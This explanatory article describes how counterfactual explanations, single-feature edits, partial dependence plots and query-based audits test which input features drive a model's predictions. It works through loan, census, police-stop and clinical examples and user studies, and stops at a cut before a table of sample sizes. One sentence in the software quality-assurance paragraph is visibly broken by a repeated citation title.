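# Counterfactual explanations as a check on a model's sensitivity to its input features

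## What a counterfactual query asks of a model

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is an input close to the original one for which the model gives a different prediction, together with a list of the differences. In the best-known example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved the same applicant at £45,000. Philosophers studied such statements long before computer scientists did. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of counterfactuals to explain predictive models to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost, which explained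 why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by listing the words whose absence would have changed the label.

Much of the later work is about how people can get a better decision next time. The technique also helps people who build or audit models, because it shows which parts of the input the predictions depend on. An auditor only needs to submit inputs and read outputs, so the method works even on models whose internals are secret or too complicated to follow.

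Here, a model is a function that takes a set of features and returns a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. A feature is one item of input, such as age, income or a sentence in a prompt. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender whose model has two features, annual salary and savings. The score is the salary plus five times the savings. If the lender approves only applicants who score $225,000 or more, it refuses an applicant who earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, because that applicant scores $200,000.

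### Three queries about one applicant

In a single-feature edit, the auditor changes one feature, holds every other feature fixed and runs the model again. Raising the salary to $85,000 gives a score of $210,000, which is still a refusal. Raising it to $100,000 gives $225,000 and an approval. The auditor must choose the feature and the size of the change beforehand, and learns nothing about changes they didn't try.

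An auditor with no particular feature in mind can search the lender's records for the most similar applicant whom the model approved. That record is the nearest counterfactual example. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a Google program for probing models, phrases the query as "Who is the person most similar to person X who got a loan?" To answer it, the auditor needs a distance measure, a rule for how far apart two inputs are. Suppose that salaries in the lender's records typically vary by $20,000 and savings by $10,000, and that the auditor measures differences in those units and adds them up. An approved applicant with a salary of $78,000 and savings of $31,000 is then 0.75 units away from the refused one. Another, with $104,000 and $25,000, is 1.45 units away, so the first is nearest. That applicant differs from the refused one in both features, so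 the comparison alone does not show which difference mattered. Changing one feature at a time shows that savings mattered more. The higher salary alone brings the score to only $203,000, while the higher savings alone bring it to $230,000.

The remaining option is to construct an input rather than look one up in the records. A search algorithm that can try any combination of values finds that savings of $30,000, with the salary unchanged, are enough to change the model's output. This synthetic counterfactual is only 0.5 units away, closer than either recorded applicant. The drawback is that it may not resemble anyone in the records, which hardly matters with two features but can matter a great deal with fifty.

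| Input | Salary | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicant | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refusal |
| Single-feature edit of salary | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refusal |
| Nearest counterfactual example | $78,000 | $31,000 | $233,000 | Approval |
| Synthetic counterfactual | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | Approval |

### The search for a synthetic counterfactual

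Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two parts. The model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. Many such statements are true of any one prediction. The ideal one, on their account, alters the values as little as possible, and to find it they look for the input x′ that minimises

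λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the trained model and y′ is the target score. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the data, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output fits the target. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train a model this way could also carry out the search.

The squared term is the gap between the prediction and the target, and d is the distance from the original. The two conflict because closing the gap means moving the input away from the original. A higher weight λ moves the input further to close more of the gap, and in practice the user starts with a low value and raises it step by step. For the loan applicant, with money in thousands of dollars and distance in the units above, a λ of 0.0004 or less leaves the input unchanged. At 0.001 the search stops at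 savings of $28,000 and a score of $215,000, and at 0.01 it stops at $29,800 and $224,000. The gap keeps shrinking as λ rises but never quite closes, so the user has to decide how near is near enough or aim slightly past the threshold.

For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of the recorded values from their own median) and adding up the results. A feature that varies widely in the data can then change more for the same distance. Adding plain differences, rather than their squares, also favours answers that change few features. In the loan example, only savings change, because one unit of distance raises the score by $50,000 through savings and by only $20,000 through salary.

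Karimi and colleagues write the problem slightly differently, minimising the distance on the condition that the decision differs and allowing a further condition that the result be plausible. Either way, the answer is rarely unique. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, notes that an ordinary classifier has infinitely many inputs on each side of its decision boundary, and that much of the field's effort has gone into choosing among them. Some methods use a second model to favour realistic-looking inputs. Altmeyer objects that the result may then reflect the second model, and that plausible counterfactuals exist for even the most fragile classifiers. The objection seems right when the aim is to test a model, because a counterfactual that looks sensible due to a second model is poor evidence about the one being tested.

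### When a query becomes a check

The finding that savings of $30,000 would have changed the decision counts as a pass or a failure only if somebody stated beforehand whether the prediction should change, stay the same or move in a given direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software that is built around such statements. Replacing one city with another in a customer's tweet to an airline should not change the sentiment that the software detects. Adding "You are lame." should not raise the sentiment score by more than 0.1. If two questions both ask for the population of England, and the tester changes England to Turkey in one of them, the software should classify them as different questions. None of these tests requires a correct label for the original input, so testers can run them in bulk on unlabelled data.

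The credit version is just as simple. *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance* gives the example that *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance* (2025)

 files under "decrease": a new bankruptcy record should lower a credit rating. It also reports a fault on EURES, the European job-search portal, where adding a restrictive keyword to a search increased the number of results.

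Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write such expectations as formulas, with f(x) the score before the edit, f(x′) the score after it and ε a tolerance:

- The score should not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε
- The score should not rise: f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε
- The score should not change: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

They set ε at 0.01 for the directional checks and 0.05 for the last one. In a small pilot on heart-disease records, one expectation was that a worse reading of ST depression, an electrocardiogram measure, should not lower the predicted risk. A logistic regression violated this expectation for 53 of 61 patients because it had learned a negative coefficient for ST depression. The failure shows only a mismatch between the model and the expectation. The model may be wrong, someone may have coded the outcome backwards, or the expectation may not hold when every other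 feature stays fixed. No clinician had yet reviewed the pilot's expectations.

We can also check the results of a counterfactual search against what we expect. If race should play no part in a prediction, the model fails the check when a counterfactual changes a person's race, as some did in a law-school experiment by Wachter and colleagues. A prediction that stays the same when an input changes can also be a finding, if someone expected it to change. A researcher in one of Wexler and colleagues' case studies discovered a bug that way.

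Anyone stating the expectation must also specify whether it concerns the score or the decision. The raise to $85,000 moves the loan applicant's score by $10,000 but leaves the refusal in place, so a test that records only decisions would show no response from a model that uses salary. Near the threshold, a raise of just $500 turns a refusal at $224,500 into an approval, though the model uses salary in the same way in both cases. Whether an edit flips the decision therefore depends on how close the input was to the threshold, and a lender who moves the threshold changes which edits cause flips without changing the model.

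### One input and many

A result for one applicant is local and may not hold for the next, so a general claim about the model requires testing the same edit on many inputs. One global measure is feature sensitivity, which is how often two inputs that differ in only one feature receive different predictions. Under the loan rule, a $10,000 raise changes the decision for exactly those applicants who score at least $215,000 and less than $225,000. If 8% of applicants are in that range, the feature sensitivity for this edit is 8%, even though everyone's score rises by the same amount.

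A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, summarises scores instead of flips. To draw one for salary, the analyst assigns a salary of, say, $60,000 to every applicant in the dataset, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. That average is one point on the plot. Repeating the procedure at other salaries gives the curve. For N records, its height at value v is

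(1/N) · Σ f(v, the other features of record i)

with the sum running over all N records.

Averaging over records can hide a feature's effect. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 records in which each unit of one feature raised or lowered the outcome by 5, depending on the sign of another feature. They trained a model of many small decision trees on the data, and its partial dependence plot was almost flat because the two opposite slopes cancelled. They proposed drawing a separate curve for each record, in what they called an individual conditional expectation plot. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. On Boston housing data, the average curve for the age of homes was also nearly flat, but the individual curves suggested that age raised the predicted price in districts with larger homes and lowered it elsewhere.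 *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) repeats the warning for engineering models.

For some models, averaging cannot hide effects in this way. The loan rule adds its features together, so its individual curves are parallel and their average has the same slope. In the heart-disease pilot, adding five years to a patient's age never broke the expectation for the logistic regression, which has one coefficient for age and so moves every patient's prediction in the same direction. It did break the expectation for 20 of the 61 patients under the random forest, which can respond to age differently in different patients.

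### The model and the world

Researchers in causal inference use the word "counterfactual" differently, which causes confusion. Shmueli and colleagues treat both uses as if-then statements whose "if" part did not happen. In causal inference, the researcher fixes the "if", such as a patient taking a drug, and estimates the "then", an outcome in the world. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the researcher relies on group averages and on assumptions about how the data arose. For a counterfactual explanation, the researcher instead fixes the "then", a different prediction, and searches for an "if" that produces it. Anyone with access to the model can observe both predictions by running it on the same applicant with and without the change, and the comparison is exact if the model is deterministic.

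A counterfactual query gives an exact answer only about the model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without a causal model of the world because they thought accurate ones were hard to build and unnecessary for their purpose. Karimi and colleagues show that this leaves out how a change in one feature can affect others. Changing only the loan applicant's salary to $85,000 gave a score of $210,000 and a refusal. But if people like the applicant save 30% of their salary, a real raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and the score would reach $225,000, an approval. Both results are correct, but the single-feature edit shows how the model uses salary rather than what would happen after a real raise.

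A counterfactual can also change the prediction without changing the outcome. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who opens dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score and becomes no likelier to repay. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that this is common because predictive models exploit any useful association, so a feature with no effect on the outcome can still affect the prediction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) mentions keywords in a CV, which may go along with aptitude but do not create it. Such a counterfactual would mislead an applicant who wants advice, but an auditor would want to know about it because it exposes a feature that people can game.

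A feature's effect on a model's prediction can even run in the opposite direction to its effect in the world. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulated parents' income, school funding and graduates' starting salaries. In their simulation, higher parental income lowered the starting salary when school funding stayed fixed. A random forest trained on the data predicted a higher salary instead, probably because income and funding rose together in the data and the forest could not separate their effects. Changing only parental income in a counterfactual query would have described the forest accurately but given the wrong direction for income's effect in the simulated world.

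## Case reports and interviews from practitioners

Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018 so that people could run counterfactual queries without writing code. The paper Wexler and colleagues published the following year includes three cases in which users had learned something unexpected about a model. Users load a trained model and a dataset, and each record appears as a dot. Selecting a dot shows the record's features and the model's score. The user can then change a feature's value and rerun the model, find the nearest counterfactual example, or draw a partial dependence plot. Wexler and colleagues had hoped journalists, activists and civil-society groups would use the tool, but because it requires a trained model and a dataset, they designed it for people with some experience of machine learning.

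### How the tool finds the nearest counterfactual example

The tool compares two records one feature at a time. For a numeric feature such as age, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset. For a categorical feature such as occupation, the distance is zero if both records have the same value. If they have different values, it is the probability that two records picked at random from the dataset would share a value. When a share p₁ of the records has the first value, p₂ the second and so on, that probability is

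p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Two equally common values are therefore 0.5 apart. With a 90–10 split, the distance rises to 0.82, and with 100 equally common values it falls to 0.01. This makes some sense, because you learn little about two records from a mismatch if almost any two records would mismatch.

The user chooses how to combine the distances. The L1 total adds them up. The L2 total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Suppose one record differs from the original by 1 unit in a single feature, and another differs by 0.6 units in each of two features. The first record is nearer under L1, where the totals are 1 and 1.2, but the second is nearer under L2, where they are 1 and about 0.85. L1 is the default because Wexler and colleagues considered it more intuitive for non-experts.

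For a classifier, the tool then picks the record with the smallest total among those with a different prediction. A regression model predicts a number rather than a class, so the user has to decide how big a difference in the prediction counts. The default is one standard deviation of the model's predictions, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from PAIR, the Google group that made the tool. If a model's predicted house prices have a standard deviation of $80,000, the tool returns the most similar house whose predicted price is at least $80,000 higher or lower. The default distance measure ignores any feature that has a different value in every record, as images and long texts usually do. Users can also supply their own distance measure.

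The tool searches only the records that the user has loaded, so the answer depends on that sample. In a small sample, even the nearest counterfactual example may differ from the original in many features.

### A census record with a puzzling counterfactual

Wexler and colleagues demonstrated the tool on 500 people from a US census dataset, using a neural network and a linear classifier that each predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They selected a person about whom the two models disagreed. This person had a capital gain of $3,411, and the neural network gave a score of 0.336 for a high income, below the threshold of 0.5. When they raised the capital gain to $20,000 and changed nothing else, the score rose to 0.991.

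That edit suggests that the network associates larger capital gains with higher incomes. But the nearest counterfactual example, a person whom the network classified as a high earner, had no capital gain. This person was also slightly younger and worked longer hours, so the missing gain might have made no difference, or might even have counted against a high-earner classification but been outweighed by the longer hours.

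The partial dependence plot showed that the linear classifier's score moved in only one direction as the capital gain grew. The network's score started fairly high at zero, dropped for small gains and rose again for large ones. About 90% of the people in the data had a capital gain of zero, and the rest had gains of up to $100,000. The network had learned that a small gain went with a low income and a large gain with a high one, while a gain of zero was not a clear sign of either. Increasing or decreasing the gain from $3,411 could therefore raise the score, and the single-feature edit and the nearest counterfactual example had each revealed one side of the dip.

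The dip would have been easy to miss on the plot too. By default, the tool calculates the curve at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If the highest gain is $100,000, the first two values are zero and about $11,000, so a user has to enter a narrower range to see what happens around $3,411. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a practical advantage with the census data. The median absolute deviation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed, can't be used as a divisor for any feature that has the same value in most records, because it is zero.

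The dip may reflect a real pattern, in which case the linear classifier gets it wrong. Someone who expects predicted income never to fall as capital gains rise would call the dip a fault.

### Two bugs at a technology company

The first of the three case studies concerns a regression model that a large technology company was already using. A researcher there wanted to know how different features affected the model's predictions and loaded a random sample of 2,000 test records. After editing some values by hand, the researcher turned to partial dependence plots and noticed that the curve for one feature, which they had expected to matter a great deal, was completely flat for every record they looked at.

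A flat curve doesn't show why the model's output stays the same when the feature changes. The feature may have been useless to the model, or another feature may have carried the same information. In this case, the researcher read the code and found a bug that had for some time kept the feature from reaching the deployed model, although the model had received it in training. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence for counterfactual checks, because the researcher had a clear expectation, the edits contradicted it, and reading the code confirmed the fault.

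In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier measurement of the same kind, the time since then and some other features. The older version nearly always predicted higher values than the newer one. The engineer plotted the training data and saw that, in the older version's data, the value to be predicted was almost always higher than the earlier measurement. The code had swapped the first and last measurements, so the older version had learned to predict the first from the last. Ordinary accuracy tests had missed the mistake because the same code had prepared the test data.

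This case illustrates the value of looking at data, but it provides little evidence about counterfactual queries. Wexler and colleagues report that the engineer found the bug by comparing two models on the same inputs and then plotting the training data. None of the steps they describe depended on changing an input or finding a counterfactual.

### The model of Boston police stops

In the third case, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to know how fairly the Boston police stopped and frisked people. The police department had published more than 150,000 records of encounters from 2011 to 2015. The students trained a linear classifier on a sample of these records to predict whether the police would search or frisk the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and location of the encounter, and the officer's name.

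The students hadn't planned to look closely at the officer. But when they looked up nearest counterfactual examples, they found many that, apart from the date and time, differed from the original record only in the officer. They concluded that age, gender and race were important, as they had expected, but that the officer was the most important feature.

The tool's distance rule gives a reason to doubt the last part. What follows is an analysis of that rule, which Wexler and colleagues did not carry out, and it uses invented figures because they do not give the number of officers. Suppose that 1,000 officers each made the same number of stops. The probability that two random records share an officer is then 1 in 1,000, so changing the officer adds only 0.001 to the distance. Other changes add far more:

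| Change | Assumption about the data | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A different officer | 1,000 equally active officers | 0.001 |
| One year of age | Standard deviation of 12 years | 0.083 |
| A different race | Four groups with 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% of records | 0.39 |
| A different gender | 85% men, 15% women | 0.745 |

On these figures, a record that differs only in the officer is 83 times nearer than one that differs only by one year of age, and 745 times nearer than one that differs only in gender. If all three received the opposite prediction, the tool would return the one with the different officer, even if gender had a much larger effect on the score. Switching to the L2 total would not help, because the total stays the same when only one feature differs.

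The officer would turn up often for other reasons too. With 1,000 officers, a record has 999 alternatives that might flip the prediction, compared with one for a feature with two values. The students also concentrated on records with scores near 0.5, where even a weak feature can tip the decision. The date and time were inputs to the model as well, so if two records differed in these and in the officer, the students could not tell from that pair which difference caused the flip. If the dataset stored dates as text, changing the date would have added almost nothing to the distance either.

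The case is therefore better evidence that the model depended on the officer than that the officer mattered most, though the students may still have been right about the ranking. They could have tested it by changing only the officer in each record, keeping the date and time fixed, and comparing the resulting changes in score with those from changing only race, age or gender. Because the classifier was linear, they could also have compared its weights directly.

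Even a correct ranking would have described the students' model rather than the police. An officer's name may be a proxy for things missing from the data, such as membership of a unit whose job is to search people. Wexler and colleagues also don't report how accurately the model predicted searches. The nearest counterfactual examples did draw the students' attention to a feature they would otherwise have neglected.

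### What cases chosen by a tool's makers leave out

Wexler and colleagues built the tool, selected the cases and wrote them up, and all three cases end in a discovery. Four teams and eight individuals at Google also tested an early version, five beginners brought their own data to a workshop, and more than 70 people attended another workshop at Harvard. The paper uses their feedback to explain the design but doesn't report how many of them found a fault, found nothing or investigated a fault that wasn't there, so readers can't work out a success rate.

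There is also no comparison with other methods. For some time, no one had noticed that one feature never reached the model, which suggests that the company's existing checks were not enough. But a short script comparing the model's inputs in training and in use might also have caught the bug. The two bugs do show that people can use the tool to find serious faults in models that look fine by ordinary measures.

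Google later made a second tool, for models that process text, called the Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020). Users can edit a text by hand or generate variants automatically, for example by swapping words or by translating a sentence into another language and back. The paper's case studies are the makers' own demonstrations on public datasets. In one, they tested how a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative handled the word "not". The model had correctly classified all 56 sentences containing "not", but it could have done so without using the word. They deleted "not" from a negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," and the prediction became strongly positive, as it should. When they restored "not" and replaced "ultimate" with "worst", the prediction was mildly positive.

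That is a sensible check, and a model that ignored "not" would have failed it, but it covers only one sentence out of 56. The gender demonstration is stronger because it uses many examples. Tenney and colleagues tested a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to. Some of the sentences had a pronoun that referred to a person in an occupation where fewer than a quarter of workers are women. On those sentences, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% of the time for female ones.

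Google no longer supports the What-If Tool. Its last release was in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats. The version 2.13 release notes for TensorBoard, the Google program that included the tool, call it "unsupported" and direct users to LIT. People can still download the code. In June 2026, an official TensorFlow guide, *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*, still explained how to use the tool but did not mention that support had ended or direct users to LIT.

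LIT has taken over many of the older tool's functions. PAIR's *Releases* records that version 0.4 added partial dependence plots and a search for small changes to tabular data that flip a prediction. LIT also works with recent language models, including Gemini and Llama. In March 2026, PAIR's project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still described it as "under active development by a small team". Development seems to have been slow, though. Version 1.3 came out in October 2024, and only a minor update, 1.3.1, had followed by April 2026.

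### Who uses explanations at work

Interviews can give a broader picture than a few success stories. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use tools for explaining models. The other 30 or so, from about 20 companies, universities and non-profits, described how their organisations used explanations. Roughly half of this group were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives.

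Most of the explanations never reached the people affected by the models' decisions. The main users were engineers and data scientists, who treated the explanations as a sanity check before deploying a model. Among other things, they checked whether the nearest training example in the opposite class made sense. The What-If Tool automates the search for that example.

The most common explanations were feature-importance scores, which credit each feature with part of a prediction. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in a summary table, six relied on such scores and only one on counterfactual explanations. In that one, a healthcare organisation wanted to flag errors in people's applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and explain how to correct them. It used a faster version of CERTIFAI, a search method for synthetic counterfactuals. Its engineers also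 averaged the distance between the original inputs and their counterfactuals to compare the robustness of different models. This example isn't fully independent of the method's makers, because two of the paper's co-authors, Shubham Sharma and Joydeep Ghosh, had helped to develop CERTIFAI.

But more organisations ran this kind of query than the label "counterfactual" covers. The remaining entry in the table is a company whose models detect adult and violent images. Its quality-assurance team searched for the smallest change to an image that would stop a model from detecting it, and treated a larger average change as a sign of a more robust model. Another organisation altered the most influential words in a post until a model switched its classification of the post between positive and negative. Bhatt and colleagues file both under adversarial training, but note that the mathematical problem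 is the same as for counterfactual explanations.

Among the data scientists who did not yet use explanations, those in finance wanted to make small changes to a model's inputs and see how much its outputs changed, since an unexpectedly large change could mean that the model was unstable. They also had a regulatory reason to run such tests, because their firms had to audit every model before using it.

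The organisations interviewed generally judged explanations against the opinion of human experts and distrusted those that disagreed with it. This works when the expert is right about what the model should be doing. But an explanation can be surprising and still describe the model correctly, as the flat curve did in the first case study. A team that trusts only explanations that match its intuition may discard the ones that would have exposed a fault.

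Bhatt and colleagues asked people what they did but not whether it worked. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network with an interest in responsible practice, and the interviews took place before chatbots came into wide use. So the interviews are better evidence of what engineers wanted from explanations in 2020 than of how common counterfactual checks are now.

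### Experiments with human users

To test whether counterfactuals help people find faults, researchers need models with known faults and a comparison group that works without counterfactuals. Few experiments have both, and the most recent ones address different questions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested displays that showed people how biased an AI adviser was, so participants did not have to find the bias themselves. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 online workers which counterfactuals they preferred. The workers chose the nearest one in only about 64% of cases, which matters more for giving advice than for auditing a model.

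*NoMatterXAI* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants used explanations to judge which of two text classifiers was less biased with respect to gender. The researchers had already measured the bias of the three models used, at 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. The explanations showed edits that left the prediction unchanged, whereas counterfactual explanations show edits that change it. For every pair of models, participants chose correctly more often than chance. But the experiment compared their results only with chance, so they might have done just as well by looking at ordinary inputs and outputs.

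The best direct test is *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), in which 240 participants looked for biases that the researchers had planted. The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped a model to tell them apart. The shape of the blocks also varied with leg position but did not help in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

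Sixt and colleagues generated the images themselves, so they could change one feature at a time and measure how the trained model responded. They recorded how often the prediction flipped. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the score's change that a straight-line relationship with the feature's change could explain. An R² near 1 means that changing the feature moved the score in a consistent direction, and an R² near 0 means that it did not.

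| Feature | Role in the training images | Predictions flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Defines the animal | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | Planted bias, helps in ambiguous cases | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Planted bias, no help in ambiguous cases | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | Unrelated | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | Unrelated | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the bend of the body flipped predictions almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks, so an auditor who only counted flips could hardly have told a planted bias from noise. Unlike the flips from changing block shape, those from bending went in no consistent direction.

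Each participant then saw one of three displays and rated which features were relevant to the model. The simplest was a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's score. The second showed synthetic counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed as the score moved towards the other type. The third grouped image regions into "concepts" that an algorithm had found inside the network. Participants who saw counterfactuals did about as well overall as those who saw the grid, though they identified some features more accurately. Participants who saw concepts did worse than those who saw the grid.

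In an earlier study with 50 people, participants had struggled to find both biases with the grid, so this result was not due to the grid making the task easy. The counterfactuals may have done no better partly because the method changed everything that affected the score at once, and participants had to disentangle colour, shape and legs by eye. Single-feature edits would have avoided this problem, but the displays did not include them. The participants were also laypeople judging invented animals, and engineers who know their own data might get more out of counterfactuals.

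It probably also matters whether people know what kind of fault to look for. The students in Boston, for instance, had no warning about the officer. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a study in which 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on misleading signals. The study didn't test counterfactual explanations, but its design would work well for them.

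In an earlier experiment on unfairness, reported in *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The training data came from Florida and had a known racial bias. Half the participants saw predictions from a model trained on the raw data, and the rest saw predictions from one trained on data adjusted to reduce the bias. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions, with one of four styles of explanation. Counterfactual explanations listed changes that would flip the prediction, such as a change of race. The other styles described the weight of each feature, gave statistics about the training data or reported what had happened to similar defendants.

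Participants rated predictions as less fair when a change of race would have flipped them, and the gap was larger with the counterfactual style than with the list of feature weights. Dodge and colleagues had also expected the counterfactual style to stand out most for the model trained on raw data. Their first analysis found no such significant effect (p = 0.66), but they found one (p = 0.03) after accounting for participants' views on the use of race. A result that depends this much on the choice of analysis needs to be replicated. Because participants were told explicitly that changing race would flip the prediction, the experiment tested how people react to evidence of unfairness more than whether they can find it.

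The experiment also shows that counterfactual explanations can miss a model's use of race. The model trained on raw data always gave African American defendants a higher risk score than otherwise identical white defendants, yet changing a defendant's race flipped the prediction in only 23 cases and left it unchanged in 992. The model's weight for race was 0.177 on the logistic scale, enough to move a predicted probability from 50% to about 54%. Race could therefore change the prediction, and appear in a counterfactual explanation, only for defendants within about four percentage points of the threshold.

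About a third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime. They did not rate the model trained on raw data as less fair than the adjusted one, and learning from an explanation that a different race would have changed a prediction did not bother them the way it bothered the others.

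## What changed and unchanged predictions can prove

The reoffending model in Dodge and colleagues' experiment used race, yet changing a defendant's race seldom changed its prediction. Wachter and colleagues had warned about such cases two years earlier. They argued that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the features the prediction depends on. In their law-school experiment, for instance, counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students.

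If a deterministic model gives different predictions for two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, that single pair proves that the model uses the feature. A model with a random element might give different predictions even for the same input, so the auditor would first have to rule out randomness as the cause. If the two predictions are the same, the pair proves only that the feature made no difference between those two inputs.

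Most counterfactuals change several features at once, so they are not responsive pairs, but an auditor can always derive one from each. The auditor starts from the original input, switches the features to their new values one at a time, and runs the model after each step. The first and last predictions differ, so the prediction must change at some step, and the inputs just before and after that step are a responsive pair. Some pairs of Boston police records differed in the officer, the date and the time. Two extra runs for each of these pairs would have shown the students at least one feature that affected the prediction.

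If the counterfactual is the nearest of all possible inputs that receive a different prediction, every change in it is needed to change the prediction. Suppose it changes race and two other features, and the auditor restores the original race. Under any distance measure that adds up the differences between features, the resulting input is closer to the original than the counterfactual is. It must therefore receive the original prediction, or it would have been the nearest counterfactual itself. The counterfactual and this new input therefore differ only in race but receive different predictions. This argument does not work for the nearest record in a dataset, or for a search that may have stopped too early. In those cases the auditor has to restore the features one at a time and run the model again for each.

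### A model with three features

A feature can matter to a model and still be missing from an explanation. Suppose a model has three features, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and returns yes when 4a + b + c is at least 5. (The example is from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* by Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), with the weights and threshold multiplied by ten to avoid decimals.) The model returns yes for only three of the eight possible inputs: (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1).

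At (1,1,1) the score is 6. Changing either b or c alone lowers it to 5, which is still a yes, while changing both lowers it to 4 and flips the answer. Changing a alone also flips the answer, so the nearest counterfactual changes a and leaves b and c as they were. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that b or c is irrelevant.

To see how often each feature matters, the auditor can go through every context, meaning every setting of the other two features.

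| Other two features, in alphabetical order | Changing a | Changing b | Changing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Flip | No flip | No flip |
| 1 and 0 | Flip | Flip | Flip |
| 0 and 1 | Flip | No flip | No flip |
| 0 and 0 | No flip | No flip | No flip |
| Responsive share | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Lawyers would call a = 1 a "but-for" cause of the yes at (1,1,1), because without it the answer would have been no. The value b = 1 is not a but-for cause, because the answer would still be yes without it as long as c = 1. Mothilal and colleagues use a broader definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, under which b = 1 is still an "actual cause" because the answer would depend on b if c were 0. They use these ideas to build scores for necessity and sufficiency.

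The shares in the table weight all four contexts equally, but other weightings are possible. Suppose that half of real applicants have a = 1 and, independently, 95% have c = 1. Changing b flips the prediction only for applicants with a = 1 and c = 0, who would then make up 2.5% of the total instead of 25%. An auditor who changed b for a handful of real applicants would probably see no flips.

### How many unchanged predictions are enough

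Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much a set of queries can guarantee and whether explanations reduce the number needed. In their framework, a data scientist holds a confidential model. An auditor sends it one input at a time and gets back a prediction and a type of explanation agreed on beforehand. After each reply, the auditor either continues or stops and gives a verdict on whether the model is sensitive to the feature being checked. The auditor knows the model's family, such as linear classifiers, but not its weights.

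The score to be audited is feature sensitivity, the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive. Yadav and colleagues define a successful auditor with two numbers, ε and δ:

- If the score is above ε, the auditor answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the score is exactly zero, the auditor always answers no.

There is no guarantee for flip rates between zero and ε, because a limited number of queries can always miss a rare enough flip. Queries can settle only questions whose answers depend entirely on a model's predictions, such as whether it is sensitive to a feature. They can't settle whether a company deleted someone's data before training, because two models with different training histories could make identical predictions.

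The simplest auditor ignores explanations, draws pairs at random and answers yes as soon as one of them is responsive. If the responsive share is s, the chance that n independent pairs show no flip is

(1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.01, this falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 random pairs without a flip rule out a responsive share of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Each pair takes two runs of the model, or 598 in total. The general formula is n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which gives the following sample sizes:

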